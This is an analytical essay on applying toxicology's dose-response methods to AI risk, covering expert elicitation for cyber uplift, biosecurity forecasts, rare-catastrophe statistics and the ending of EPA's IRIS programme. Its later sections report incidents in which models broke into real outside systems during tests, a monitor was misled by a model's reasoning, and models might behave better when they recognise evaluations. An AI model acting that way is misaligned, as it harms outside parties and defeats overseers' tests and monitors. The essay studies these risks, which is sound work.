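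Estimates of the number of criminals can be further apart than estimates of a probability, which can't exceed 100%. The human experts disagreed, for example, about how much AI would help newcomers enter the ransomware trade. Some argued that the main barrier isn't technical, since one well-known operator demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. Others thought AI would let newcomers set up on their own with old, freely available code.

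The human estimates are not necessarily more accurate than Claude's. In the human results, the average increase was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values, so a few very large answers raised it considerably. One human expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The two sets of estimates also used different doses. For the AI of October 2025, the human estimates are based on a hardest Cybench task of 11 minutes and Claude's on one of 43 minutes, because the human experts had answered for fewer tasks.

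Claude played all five characters, so their estimates are much less independent than those of five specialists would be, and their agreement is weak evidence. Claude sometimes even estimated less harm from models that could solve harder tasks.

Estimated harm fell below the baseline in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of 2025 would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. They may be right, but Murray and colleagues also point to a flaw in the estimates themselves. The baselines often had a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Suppose nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $11 million, so that the average is $2 million. An estimator who thinks AI makes a typical attack 20% worse might answer "about $1.2 million,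 give or take a little", which is 40% below the baseline average.

The two decreases are poor evidence that AI protects anyone, because the method of counting changed between the groups. A toxicologist who found fewer tumours in dosed rats than in controls might consider hormesis, but would first check that the tumours had been counted the same way in both groups.

### Objections from toxicology, and some replies

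The "response" in these curves is expert opinion. A rat study can produce results the toxicologist didn't expect, but experts can only report what they already believe or come to believe in discussion. Toxicologists sometimes use expert judgement too. In 2006, the EPA published twelve experts' estimates of how death rates rise with fine-particle air pollution. Those experts also disagreed, but they were interpreting studies that had followed hundreds of thousands of people and counted the deaths.

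Murray and colleagues reply that no comparable data exist for AI. Controlled trials would be better, but they are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic trial of state spies attacking a weapons maker. Experts can also be asked about models that don't exist yet, which a trial can't test. US nuclear regulators accept expert judgement for similar reasons. Murray and colleagues add that a number is easier to refute than a claim that AI "significantly" increases risk. This seems to be their strongest reply, because even a poor estimate is useful if somebody later checks it.

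Researchers can also check the experts by asking them questions whose answers the researchers already know, and giving more weight to those who do well, as the risk analyst Roger Cooke proposed decades ago. SaferAI's researchers gave their experts some practice in estimating, but the score they published compares each expert with the rest of the group, measuring whether those who differ from the consensus also report being less sure. An expert who agreed with eight colleagues could therefore score well even if they were all wrong.

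Drawing the curve also requires ranking tasks in a single order of difficulty and assuming that a model that can solve harder tasks is more dangerous. In the pilot, the five experts who answered both questions gave slightly lower estimates, on average, for a model that could solve the two-hour task than for one that could solve only tasks up to the 42-minute one. One expert thought the longer task was more tedious but took less creativity.

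Actual models do not follow the order either. For BountyBench, Murray and colleagues used an AI model to rank 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system they knew of had solved five, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. Starting from the easiest task, they could add up the ranks of 14 tasks without exceeding that total (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105). They therefore treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect. It gives every model a place on the axis, but two models in the same place may help an attacker in quite different ways.

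For some factors, neither AI benchmark measures anything relevant. The researchers used Cybench to predict how well criminals would negotiate a ransom, reasoning that its cryptography exercises give some indication of how well the criminals could encrypt the files. They accept that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

The stages of an attack also depend on one another, so multiplying their average success rates can give the wrong answer. Suppose an attack has three stages, and half of all firms have poor defences. Attackers pass each stage 90% of the time at those firms and 30% of the time at the rest, which have good defences. The average for each stage is 60%, and multiplying gives 0.6³, or 22%. The true success rate is (0.9³ + 0.3³) ÷ 2, or 38%, because attackers who pass the first stage are mostly inside the poorly defended firms.

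Murray and colleagues anticipated this, so they ask experts for the chance of passing each stage given that the attacker has passed the one before. In the example, the right answers would be 60%, 75% and 84%, which multiply to 38%. But an expert who pictures a typical firm will say 60% each time, and the results would not show the mistake. The method also leaves out some links between factors. For example, if AI makes an attack more likely to succeed, more criminals will presumably try it, but the simulation does not include this effect.

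The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and suggest using the results for comparisons and for setting priorities. Even these uses need care, because the ranking of the nine scenarios depends partly on how the simulated experts handled lopsided baselines, which has nothing to do with AI. The breakdown into factors is probably more useful than the ranking, because a security firm or an insurer can see from it which number to measure.

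### Conditional estimates for biological weapons

For biological weapons, some researchers start from a hypothetical trial result, which is closer to harm than an AI benchmark score, so experts have less to guess. In GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) supposes that a trial finds AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that a second study, of the operational side of an attack, finds a significant result. Righetti then uses historical cases, expert elicitation and comparisons with similar events to estimate how much such AI would raise the annual probability that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic. Halstead and Righetti (2025) have made similar conditional estimates, according to Murray and colleagues.

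This approach has the advantage of specifying in advance which trial result would matter. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial comes close to testing the first condition, though with stand-in tasks. Its results do not quite rule out a rise as large as the one Righetti describes, because the uncertainty interval for the success rate with AI extended to about 17%, compared with a rate of 6.6% without AI. To have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 16.6%, researchers would need about 260 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

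The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a larger elicitation, with 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading forecasters. They estimated the annual risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached a specified level of performance, which gives a dose-response curve with two points.

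With 46 experts, the estimate depends much less on any one person than SaferAI's estimates do. But nobody will be able to check it against events. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. Even at 1.5% a year, it would take about 200 years to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

### What the attacks of 2026 can test

Cyberattacks happen every day, so forecasts about them can be checked against real events. Murray and colleagues propose testing their own work this way. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but consistent yearly estimates of real damage show no change, they would count that as significant evidence against the model.

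The scores they used date from October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve about half of Cybench and the best published system had solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The best models of late 2026 have very probably passed the level the researchers called saturated. For example, OpenAI's Astra has reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires at least as much capability as BountyBench's tasks. The saturation estimates, made as forecasts about future AI, can now be compared with the present.

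In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

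This agrees with the direction of SaferAI's estimates but does not test their size, since a rise of 50% and a rise of 500% would both be marked. The agency's description also suggests that each attacker is making more attempts, whereas in the simulated experts' estimates this factor was not the main cause of the increase in any scenario. But a rise in the number of attackers could produce the same pattern, and the report does not separate the two.

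Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the best AI. But a criminal with a cheap open model receives a smaller dose than the highest benchmark score implies, so the fair comparison is with the scores of the models that criminals actually use.

The figures on software flaws are more precise but measure harm less directly. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

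Even so, doubling the number of exploited flaws may not double the damage. Criminals may use one flaw against a single firm or against ten thousand. Defenders also learn what to repair when a flaw is recorded, and attackers may not yet have exploited the newest ones. In the ransomware scenario, the figure is mainly relevant to gaining entry, which is one of nine stages.

Worldwide totals of ransom payments are too coarse to help. In the baseline, the ten gangs collect about $21 million a year in ransoms. A tenfold rise would add $190 million, or 23% of the $813 million in ransomware payments that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. Payments fell by 36% that year, so an ordinary swing could hide the whole increase.

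A better test would count only attacks that fit the scenario. The rough multiplication above gives 128 successful attacks a year without AI and about 620 at saturation. If insurers handled a tenth of these, they would see about 13 claims a year without AI and 62 at saturation, a difference far too large to be chance. Murray and colleagues complain that much of the data they need is private, but insurers could publish these counts without naming their clients. Researchers could register their predictions beforehand.

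If the claims rose that much, the experts would have forecast the total well, but something other than AI might have caused the rise. If the claims stayed flat, either AI helped the gangs less than the experts expected or firms improved their defences, which the scenarios don't account for. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would have to record which attacks involved AI and how many attempts succeeded and failed.

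## Where the analogy with chemicals fails

If ransomware claims stayed flat because firms had improved their defences, the curve from AI capability to harm would have moved while researchers were checking it. A chemical's dose-response curve doesn't move like this. A solvent, for example, damages livers in the same way this year as last year. Criminals also seek out weaker targets, which a chemical cannot do. These are among several differences between AI and chemicals, and toxicology or a neighbouring field has some kind of answer to most of them.

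### Attackers who respond to the risk assessment

The US government has already tried using a method built for accidents to estimate the harm from deliberate attacks. In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reviewed the assessment and found problems ranging from mathematical mistakes to the way it represented terrorists.

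DHS used an *event tree*, a branching diagram of possible events, with 17 stages. Terrorists choose a type of target, then an agent, then a way to spread it, and so on until the authorities detect the attack. Experts gave a probability to every branch. According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the review, DHS credited studies of nuclear reactor safety as the basis for this approach. DHS treated a terrorist's decision as a random event, much as a reactor analyst treats the failure of a pump. It also divided its results by an undisclosed constant to make the average risks of all the agents add up to 1, so officials could see which agent ranked highest but not how many deaths to expect.

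The main objection from several members of the review committee, set out in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), is that experts shouldn't estimate terrorists' choices as they would the chance of an earthquake, because terrorists pick whatever best serves their aims. Parnell and colleagues argue that before September 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to planes as a weapon, and so would have dismissed the risk. But any fully specified plan is improbable, and DHS added up as many as 192,928 scenarios for a single agent, so the total need not be small. The harder problem is that the right probabilities depend on what the attackers know.

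*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses invented examples to show how attackers who learn of a risk estimate can make it wrong or make it come true. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attackers learn the ranking. Cautious attackers might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, which seem unlikely to work. They would then choose the third, making the ranking wrong. Other attackers might trust the experts and choose whichever attack was ranked first, so even a random ranking would come true.

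Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker who cares only about success can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B will work, and switch to A if it won't. The expected deaths are as follows.

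| Defence | Attacker cannot check plan B | Attacker can check plan B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Partial protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence changes from the second row to the third, although neither plan is more likely to work. With no defence, the ability to check raises expected deaths by 20%. This matters for AI, which Brown and Cox had no reason to discuss in 2011. A model could help attackers considerably just by identifying which of their plans would fail, and an uplift trial in which everyone attempts the same assigned task would not detect this help.

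Fewer attacks would take place if the attacker could check both plans, because an attacker who learned that neither would work would stay at home. Brown and Cox also suggest that the defender's risk is lowest in this case, but the chance of a successful attack would still be 72%, the same as when the attacker can check only B and higher than the 60% when the attacker can check neither.

Records of past attacks can also mislead. In a hypothetical example from Brown and Cox, attacks of type A have succeeded 505 times out of 1,100 and attacks of type B 110 times out of 1,011. A defender would guard against A based on these totals, but they don't separate the attackers by skill.

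| Attackers | Success rate, type A | Success rate, type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups, but it looks harder in the totals because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. If better defences against A led every attacker to switch to B, and each group's success rate against B stayed the same, successes would rise from 615 to about 1,030. An assessor who fitted a curve to past cyberattacks could also misjudge which targets are harder if the most skilled criminals had mostly chosen one kind.

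Ezell and colleagues defended DHS's approach in 2010, arguing that all probabilities depend on what the assessor knows, whether they concern earthquakes or terrorists. They are right in principle, since an expert could allow for the chance that an attacker will check plan B. Brown and Cox reply that asking analysts to imagine what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts do not. They prefer a defence that works reasonably well under all the plausible possibilities. The review committee proposed models that calculate the attackers' best response to each defence, so that experts need not guess it. But someone must still specify what the attackers want and can do.

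Biologists can offer a better reply, because they already work with dose-response curves that shift over time, and these curves are still useful if someone measures them often enough. As bacteria evolve, it takes more of an antibiotic to stop them. In the mid-1940s, doctors cured gonorrhoea with about 160,000 units of penicillin, and by the 1970s the recommended dose in the United States was 4.8 million units. Hospital laboratories therefore test bacteria from current patients, and expert committees regularly revise the concentrations at which they call a strain resistant. Resistance can also be slowed. Farmers whose crops produce their own insecticide often plant some ordinary crops nearby, where susceptible insects survive and breed with resistant ones.

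Re-measuring works for common cyberattacks, which happen every day and leave evidence, but not for attacks so rare that there is nothing to re-measure. Attackers, unlike bacteria, can also read a risk assessment and wait for defenders to relax their precautions. A criminal group can change its methods in an afternoon, while resistance in bacteria usually takes months or years to spread.

### A product that changes with every release

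Formaldehyde is the same today as when rats breathed it in the 1980s, but developers replace their AI models every few months. Users also change what a model can do by giving it new tools or retraining it. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which adding missing tools often raised performance by more than 10%. A slow study may therefore describe a product that few people still use. For example, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and its results came out in 2026.

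Toxicologists also have more chemicals than they can test, so they use *read-across*. They apply data on a well-studied chemical to a similar one that lacks data, assuming that similar substances have similar effects. *Read-across for toxicological data gap filling* (Cronin and Schultz, 2026) describes the approach as mature and widely used. AI developers do something comparable, though they don't call it read-across. A developer that repeats its full tests only after a fourfold increase in effective compute is assuming that, below that threshold, the earlier model's results still apply to the new one.

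Regulators have often rejected read-across, though. European law requires companies to supply safety data on the chemicals they sell, and lets them propose read-across in place of a new animal study. *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance* counted 81 proposals for tests that involved read-across. Regulators approved 50 of them at least in part, but in many of these approvals they noted that accepting the testing plan did not mean accepting the read-across. By August 2023, with many more decisions published, the European Chemicals Agency had accepted 49% of 304 read-across arguments. Slides published by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2025) report that read-across frequently failed the chemicals agency's compliance checks because companies had documented their cases poorly, identified the substances inadequately or given too little evidence that the two would behave alike.

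One scientific reason for caution is the *activity cliff*, where a small change in structure causes a large change in effect. Methanol differs from ethanol, the alcohol in wine, by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, but a small glass of methanol can blind or kill because the body turns it into formic acid. Cronin and Schultz warn that simple scores for structural similarity miss such cliffs because they don't account for how a chemical causes harm. They also say that toxicologists have limited knowledge of how common the problem is.

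AI models also appear to have activity cliffs, where a small difference between two models leads to a large difference in behavior. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that eight of its production models never attacked an outside company in a simplified simulation. A variant of one of them, trained to be more willing to exploit flaws in its tasks, did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic also trained two versions of its model Mythos 5, one with extra exercises in respecting limits and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the variation between earlier training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers dropping the exercises a mistake that probably made the model less safe.

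Effective compute and AI benchmark scores resemble the simple similarity scores that Cronin and Schultz distrust. A toxicologist comparing two molecules knows the full structure of both and often has some idea of the mechanism. AI developers know all of a model's weights but usually can't work out from them how it will behave. They can, however, repeat an automated test on a new version within days, while a lifetime study in rats takes about two years. So they need read-across mainly for evidence that is slow to collect, such as human trials. But once a model's weights are public, thousands of people can retrain it, and the developer will never see most of the resulting versions.

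### Models that notice a test

Anthropic's September report describes four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of behaviour this serious. It adds that future models may recognise evaluations and behave better only during them.

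A model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, whereas a rat's liver responds the same way whether or not the rat is in a study. Tests of such a model can underestimate or overestimate how often it does harm in real use. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 1% of tests. If it recognises 90% of them as tests and never acts harmfully in those, its rate in the rest is 10%, and its rate in real use may be 10% too. Suppose a second model does harm only when it believes it is in a simulation, and then 30% of the time. If it believes this in every test but in only 1% of real situations, its rate is 30% in tests and 0.3% in real use. A safety factor can't correct for these errors unless the assessor knows which kind of model they have.

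The nearest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. US regulators announced in 2015 that some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The European Union later added tests on real roads. AI developers can similarly monitor their models in ordinary use, and this works well for frequent, small harms. But the first observation of a catastrophic action in ordinary use could come too late.

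### A thousand deaths, or a small chance of a million

Suppose a country of 100 million people faces two dangers. A chemical in the food gives each person an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of dying each year. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill a million people at random.

| | Chemical | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Yearly risk to each person | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
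| Deaths in a typical year | about 940 to 1,060 | none |
| Standard deviation of yearly deaths | about 32 | about 31,600 |
| Chance of more than 10,000 deaths in a year | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of ten years without a death | practically zero | 99% |

A regulator who looked only at the first two rows would treat these dangers as equal. Health statistics would show within a year if the chemical became twice as deadly, but establishing that the attack had become twice as likely would probably take more than ten thousand years of records. The consequences also differ, because hospitals can treat people who fall ill one by one over a year but not a million at once.

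Toxicologists could reply that they have never claimed to handle disasters. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. For such accidents, toxicologists supply the curve relating gas concentration to the share of people who die, and engineers estimate how often leaks happen. Engineers then plot the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people against N. For the chemical in the example, that frequency would fall to almost zero just above 1,000 deaths, while for the attack it would stay at 1 in 1,000 up to a million deaths. Risk can also be expressed as the average loss in the worst cases, one of the options Ziosi and colleagues list. Over the worst 1% of years, the average is about 1,080 deaths for the chemical and 100,000 for the attack.

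These measures address the complaint about averages, but an assessor still needs a way to estimate the 1 in 1,000. Assessors also have to know which failures will happen together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same AI model, and each has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, about 10 hospitals will have one each year, and 100 failures in the same year are practically impossible. If a single flaw in the model causes them all, all 1,000 hospitals will have a failure in the same year, on average once a century, and none will in the other years. An assessor couldn't tell these cases apart by testing the model at one hospital.

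### What epidemic models and reactor studies handle better

Risk assessors have spent decades studying infectious diseases, which spread, and nuclear accidents, which almost never happen. Their methods don't rely on a large set of separate cases like those in a rat study.

Microbiologists have their own dose-response formula. If each germ that a person swallows has an independent chance r of starting an infection, then

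probability of infection = 1 − e^(−r × d),

where d is the average number swallowed. At low doses this is a straight line with no threshold. In 1995, DuPont and colleagues reported an experiment in which 29 healthy volunteers swallowed between 30 and a million *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. One of the five people who received the lowest dose became infected. The results as a whole fit an r of about 0.004, so a single parasite would infect about one person in 250.

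Unlike a chemical, a parasite multiplies and can infect other people. Let R be the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If R is below 1, a single case leads on average to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − R) cases, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early by chance or becomes an epidemic. In a simple model with an R of 2, the chance of dying out early is about 20%, and an epidemic infects about 80% of the population unless people act to stop it. Epidemiologists can therefore calculate the chance of a catastrophe instead of assuming that cases are independent.

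Criminal methods also spread, so the same arithmetic can illustrate the problem for AI. Suppose AI enables 100 people to carry out a new kind of fraud, and each success leads to R more on average because the criminals sell their tools or post instructions. The total is 200 frauds if R is 0.5 and 1,000 if R is 0.9. Even a perfect measurement of uplift would give 100 in both cases, although the totals differ fivefold.

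But a good formula cannot make up for missing data. DHS's detailed models of how diseases spread gave an illusion of precision. Parnell and colleagues found that the models required inputs nobody had measured for any agent on the list, including anthrax.

Reactor analysts had a different difficulty, because they wanted to estimate the frequency of meltdowns before any large commercial reactor had suffered one. Ziosi and colleagues explain that these analysts combine event trees, which work forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes, with *fault trees*, which work backwards from an accident to its causes. Meltdowns are rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to measure their failure rates. In 1975, the first large American study of this kind estimated one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

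Commercial reactors have since operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimate were right for all of these reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. This suggests that the estimate was too optimistic but doesn't prove it, and the study did not cover reactors like Chernobyl's. The estimate was still respectable for a forecast made with almost no accidents to learn from.

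Reactor analysts also study failures that share a cause. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded backup generators at several reactors. Suppose each of two generators has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when operators need it. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, both fail about 11 times in 10,000.

AI developers often rely on several layers of safeguards, which can also fail together. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later gave the record to one of its AI monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's stated reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer who multiplied the failure rates of the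 model and the monitor as if they were independent would have badly underestimated the risk of both failing.

Epidemic models are better for harms that spread and for hazards that change, since microbiologists expect new strains and keep sampling them. Reactor methods are better when there are no past catastrophes to study, provided that analysts can measure the smaller failures that lead to one. US nuclear regulators also review lesser incidents to judge how close each came to damaging a reactor core. For AI, the existing incident databases are voluntary and hard to combine, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Neither field has a good way to account for an attacker's choices, and the National Research Council criticised DHS for applying a reactor method to human attackers. Neither field deals with a subject that recognises when it is being tested.

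### Which AI harms fit the analogy best

This ranking runs from the best fit to the worst, and is a judgement based on the problems above.

1. **Gradual harm to users, such as loneliness or dependence on a chatbot.** Researchers have already run randomized trials of chatbot use, and there are many cases and no attacker. The main weakness is that the product changes, and a bad update can reach millions of people on the same day.

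2. **Mistakes by AI agents in routine work.** Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Companies can count such errors and compare them with test results. But copies of a model share its flaws, so the errors may come in clusters.

3. **Common cybercrime and fraud.** Attacks are frequent enough for researchers to keep re-measuring the curve. Attackers and defenders both adapt, so any fitted curve goes out of date and is a poor guide to what will happen after a change in defences.

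4. **Biological attacks with mass casualties.** Uplift trials can measure part of what AI adds for an attacker, and microbiologists can estimate how many people a given release would infect. Between these two stages, somebody has to decide to attack and carry out a plan, and there are very few past cases from which to estimate how often that happens. The average number of deaths would also say little about a danger that consists mostly of one rare event.

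5. **Loss of control, in which AI systems cause severe harm against their operators' wishes.** Ziosi and colleagues point out that there are no relevant historical data. No person receives a dose, and a model may behave differently in a test. The incidents that Anthropic reported are at least near misses that investigators can count and study, but a reactor analyst would know better than a toxicologist what to do with them.

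## Who chooses the assumptions, and how much risk is acceptable

A reactor analyst who studied enough near misses might one day estimate the yearly probability that an AI system causes a disaster, but someone would still have to decide whether that probability was low enough. Chemical regulators routinely make such decisions, and they have written down numerical limits on acceptable risk.

### One in 10,000 to one in a million

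For cancer caused by pollution, EPA generally treats an added lifetime risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as negligible and a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as too high. For risks in between, it considers costs, what is technically possible and how many people are exposed.

The solvent in the first section gave each person in the town a risk of 2 in 100,000, within this range. Each person in the village had a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the upper end. EPA would therefore act on the village first, even though it would expect 0.5 cancer cases there and 2 in the town. A limit on each person's risk protects people in small communities, who would get little weight if officials considered only the total number of cases. The methods of toxicology can't determine whether each person's risk or the total matters more.

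The figures for acceptable risk have a haphazard history. In 1961, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the US National Cancer Institute suggested that a risk of 1 in 100 million was "virtually" safe. The Food and Drug Administration proposed that figure in 1973 for traces of animal drugs in meat, then relaxed it to 1 in a million in 1977 because it had decided that the stricter figure would restrict useful drugs and do little for health. Like Lehman and Fitzhugh's safety factor of 100, neither figure was derived from data.

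The upper end came from a dispute over benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia. In 1987, a federal appeals court ruled that EPA must first decide what level of a toxic air pollutant is safe without considering cost, and may consider cost only when it adds a further safety margin. EPA applied this to benzene emissions in 1989. It set about 1 in 10,000 as the highest acceptable risk for the most exposed person, partly by comparison with everyday risks, and aimed to keep as many people as possible below 1 in a million. Congress referred to this approach when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990.

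An earlier dispute over benzene had led to the most important court ruling on acceptable risk. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no level was safe and chose the lowest limit industry could achieve, without estimating how many workers the change would save. The Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980. The lead opinion held that OSHA must first show a "significant" risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, it said, but a reasonable person might well call a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes significant. The opinion left OSHA to set the threshold within that million-fold range. It also allowed the agency to use cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them.

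OSHA has since treated a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working life as clearly significant. In 1987, it estimated that 45 years at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that 45 years at 1 part per million would cause about 10. It then set the limit at 1 part per million again.

### Defaults that decide the result

An acceptable level of risk is only useful with an estimate to compare it to, and the estimate depends on assumptions. For the invented chemical from the earlier sections, at a dose of 0.01 milligrams, the straight line gave a risk of 5 in 100,000, which is 50 times the goal of one in a million. The curve gave 1 in 100 million, which is one hundredth of the goal. Two officials with the same rat data and the same goal would make opposite decisions if one used the line and the other used the curve. An assumption used to fill a gap in the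 evidence is called a *default assumption*.

The 1983 Red Book committee counted about 50 points in a cancer assessment where assessors must choose between plausible inferences. It recommended written guidelines for these choices, with exceptions when the evidence on a particular chemical justified them. If agencies did not settle the choices separately from deciding how to regulate, an official who wanted a weak rule could pick assumptions that make the risk look small, then present the rule as the result of science.

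The National Research Council returned to the subject in *Science and Decisions* (2009). By then the disputes were mostly about when to abandon a default, and some assessments had taken more than a decade. The committee advised EPA to keep its defaults and replace one only when the evidence showed an alternative was clearly superior. It also asked the agency to state in advance what evidence would be enough to replace a default.

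The 2009 committee also noted that some defaults are never written down. If nobody has tested a chemical for some effect, an assessment usually contains no number for it, which in practice means a risk of zero. AI developers can create the same unwritten default. Four of the eight leading developers that Ho and Berg reviewed in 2025 had published no tests for biological risk, and readers might easily have taken the lack of results to mean there was no danger.

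### The end of EPA's central programme

EPA created the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) in 1985 because its offices had been calculating different values for the same chemical. IRIS scientists carried out the Red Book's first two steps, hazard identification and dose-response assessment. Other offices then added exposure estimates and wrote the rules. By 2026 the programme had published more than 500 assessments, which EPA, US states and other countries used to set limits for air, water and polluted land.

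On 27 April 2026, EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, effectively ended the IRIS programme with a memo to the agency's offices. *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026) directs the offices that write rules to do their own hazard and dose-response assessments and to review past decisions that relied on IRIS. The old IRIS assessments stay online, with a disclaimer that they cover only two of the four steps of risk assessment and are not necessarily meant as regulatory limits.

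One of Fotouhi's reasons is that IRIS combined so many cautious assumptions that its results became unrealistic, as happens when several factors of 10 are multiplied together. His main example is ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize hospital equipment. Critics said the IRIS value for it was at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the human body.

The value is roughly the exposure to ethylene oxide that adds a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. The body's natural level is equivalent to an exposure about 10,000 times as high, which would add a risk of 1 in 100 if risk rises in a straight line with exposure. The critics are therefore arguing that the body's own ethylene oxide cannot plausibly give cancer to 1% of people. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some time, so 1% is not obviously impossible, though nobody has shown that it is true. Fotouhi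 also cites an EPA finding that two choices, the shape of the curve and the use of an upper confidence limit, made the value up to five times too strict. Correcting a fivefold error would still leave the value 2,000 times below the natural level, so those two choices explain little of the gap.

Fotouhi's other reason is stronger. Assessors must decide which safety factors to use, how large an effect counts as harm, which group of people to protect and what dose-response curve to draw. He calls these science policy judgements and argues that they should follow from the law each office applies. He is right that they are judgements, and a law on workplaces may call for different ones from a law on drinking water. NAM, the US manufacturers' association, supported the change and had complained that IRIS did not follow the normal rulemaking procedure.

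Letting each office choose its own assumptions leads to inconsistency. If EPA's air office drew a straight line for the invented chemical and its water office used the curve, their one-in-a-million doses would differ 500-fold. Goldhaber, in *Adios, IRIS*, supports ending the programme, which had covered only about 570 of some 42,000 chemicals in commerce and took ten years to finish its ethylene oxide assessment. But she warns that EPA may recreate the problem IRIS was meant to solve. Lawyers who advise industry also expect divergent standards. Targ, Leopold and colleagues (2026) note in *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment* that the memo provides no new method or replacement values.

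Opponents mainly fear that the EPA offices that write regulations will choose assumptions to suit the rules they want. EPA had deliberately kept IRIS separate from those offices, and the Environmental Defense Fund's *"Sound Science" and dropping IRIS raise serious health risks* objects to ending that separation. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for chemical companies, environmental groups and EPA, told ProPublica that anyone who wants to ignore a permit can now cite the memo. EPA replied that nobody may ignore a rule because of the memo, and that changing a permit or standard still requires public participation. ProPublica also reported that Fotouhi used to represent Medline, a company that uses ethylene oxide. EPA said he had complied with its ethics rules.

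The 1983 committee advised writing down the assumptions before anyone knows which rule they will produce. It did not ask for assessors to work in a separate office, so moving the work does not in itself go against its advice. The memo sets no common defaults and lets each office decide how to publish its values. The memo and the proposals on formaldehyde and radiation suggest that an administration can change many limits without a new law or experiment.

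### A warning about measurement

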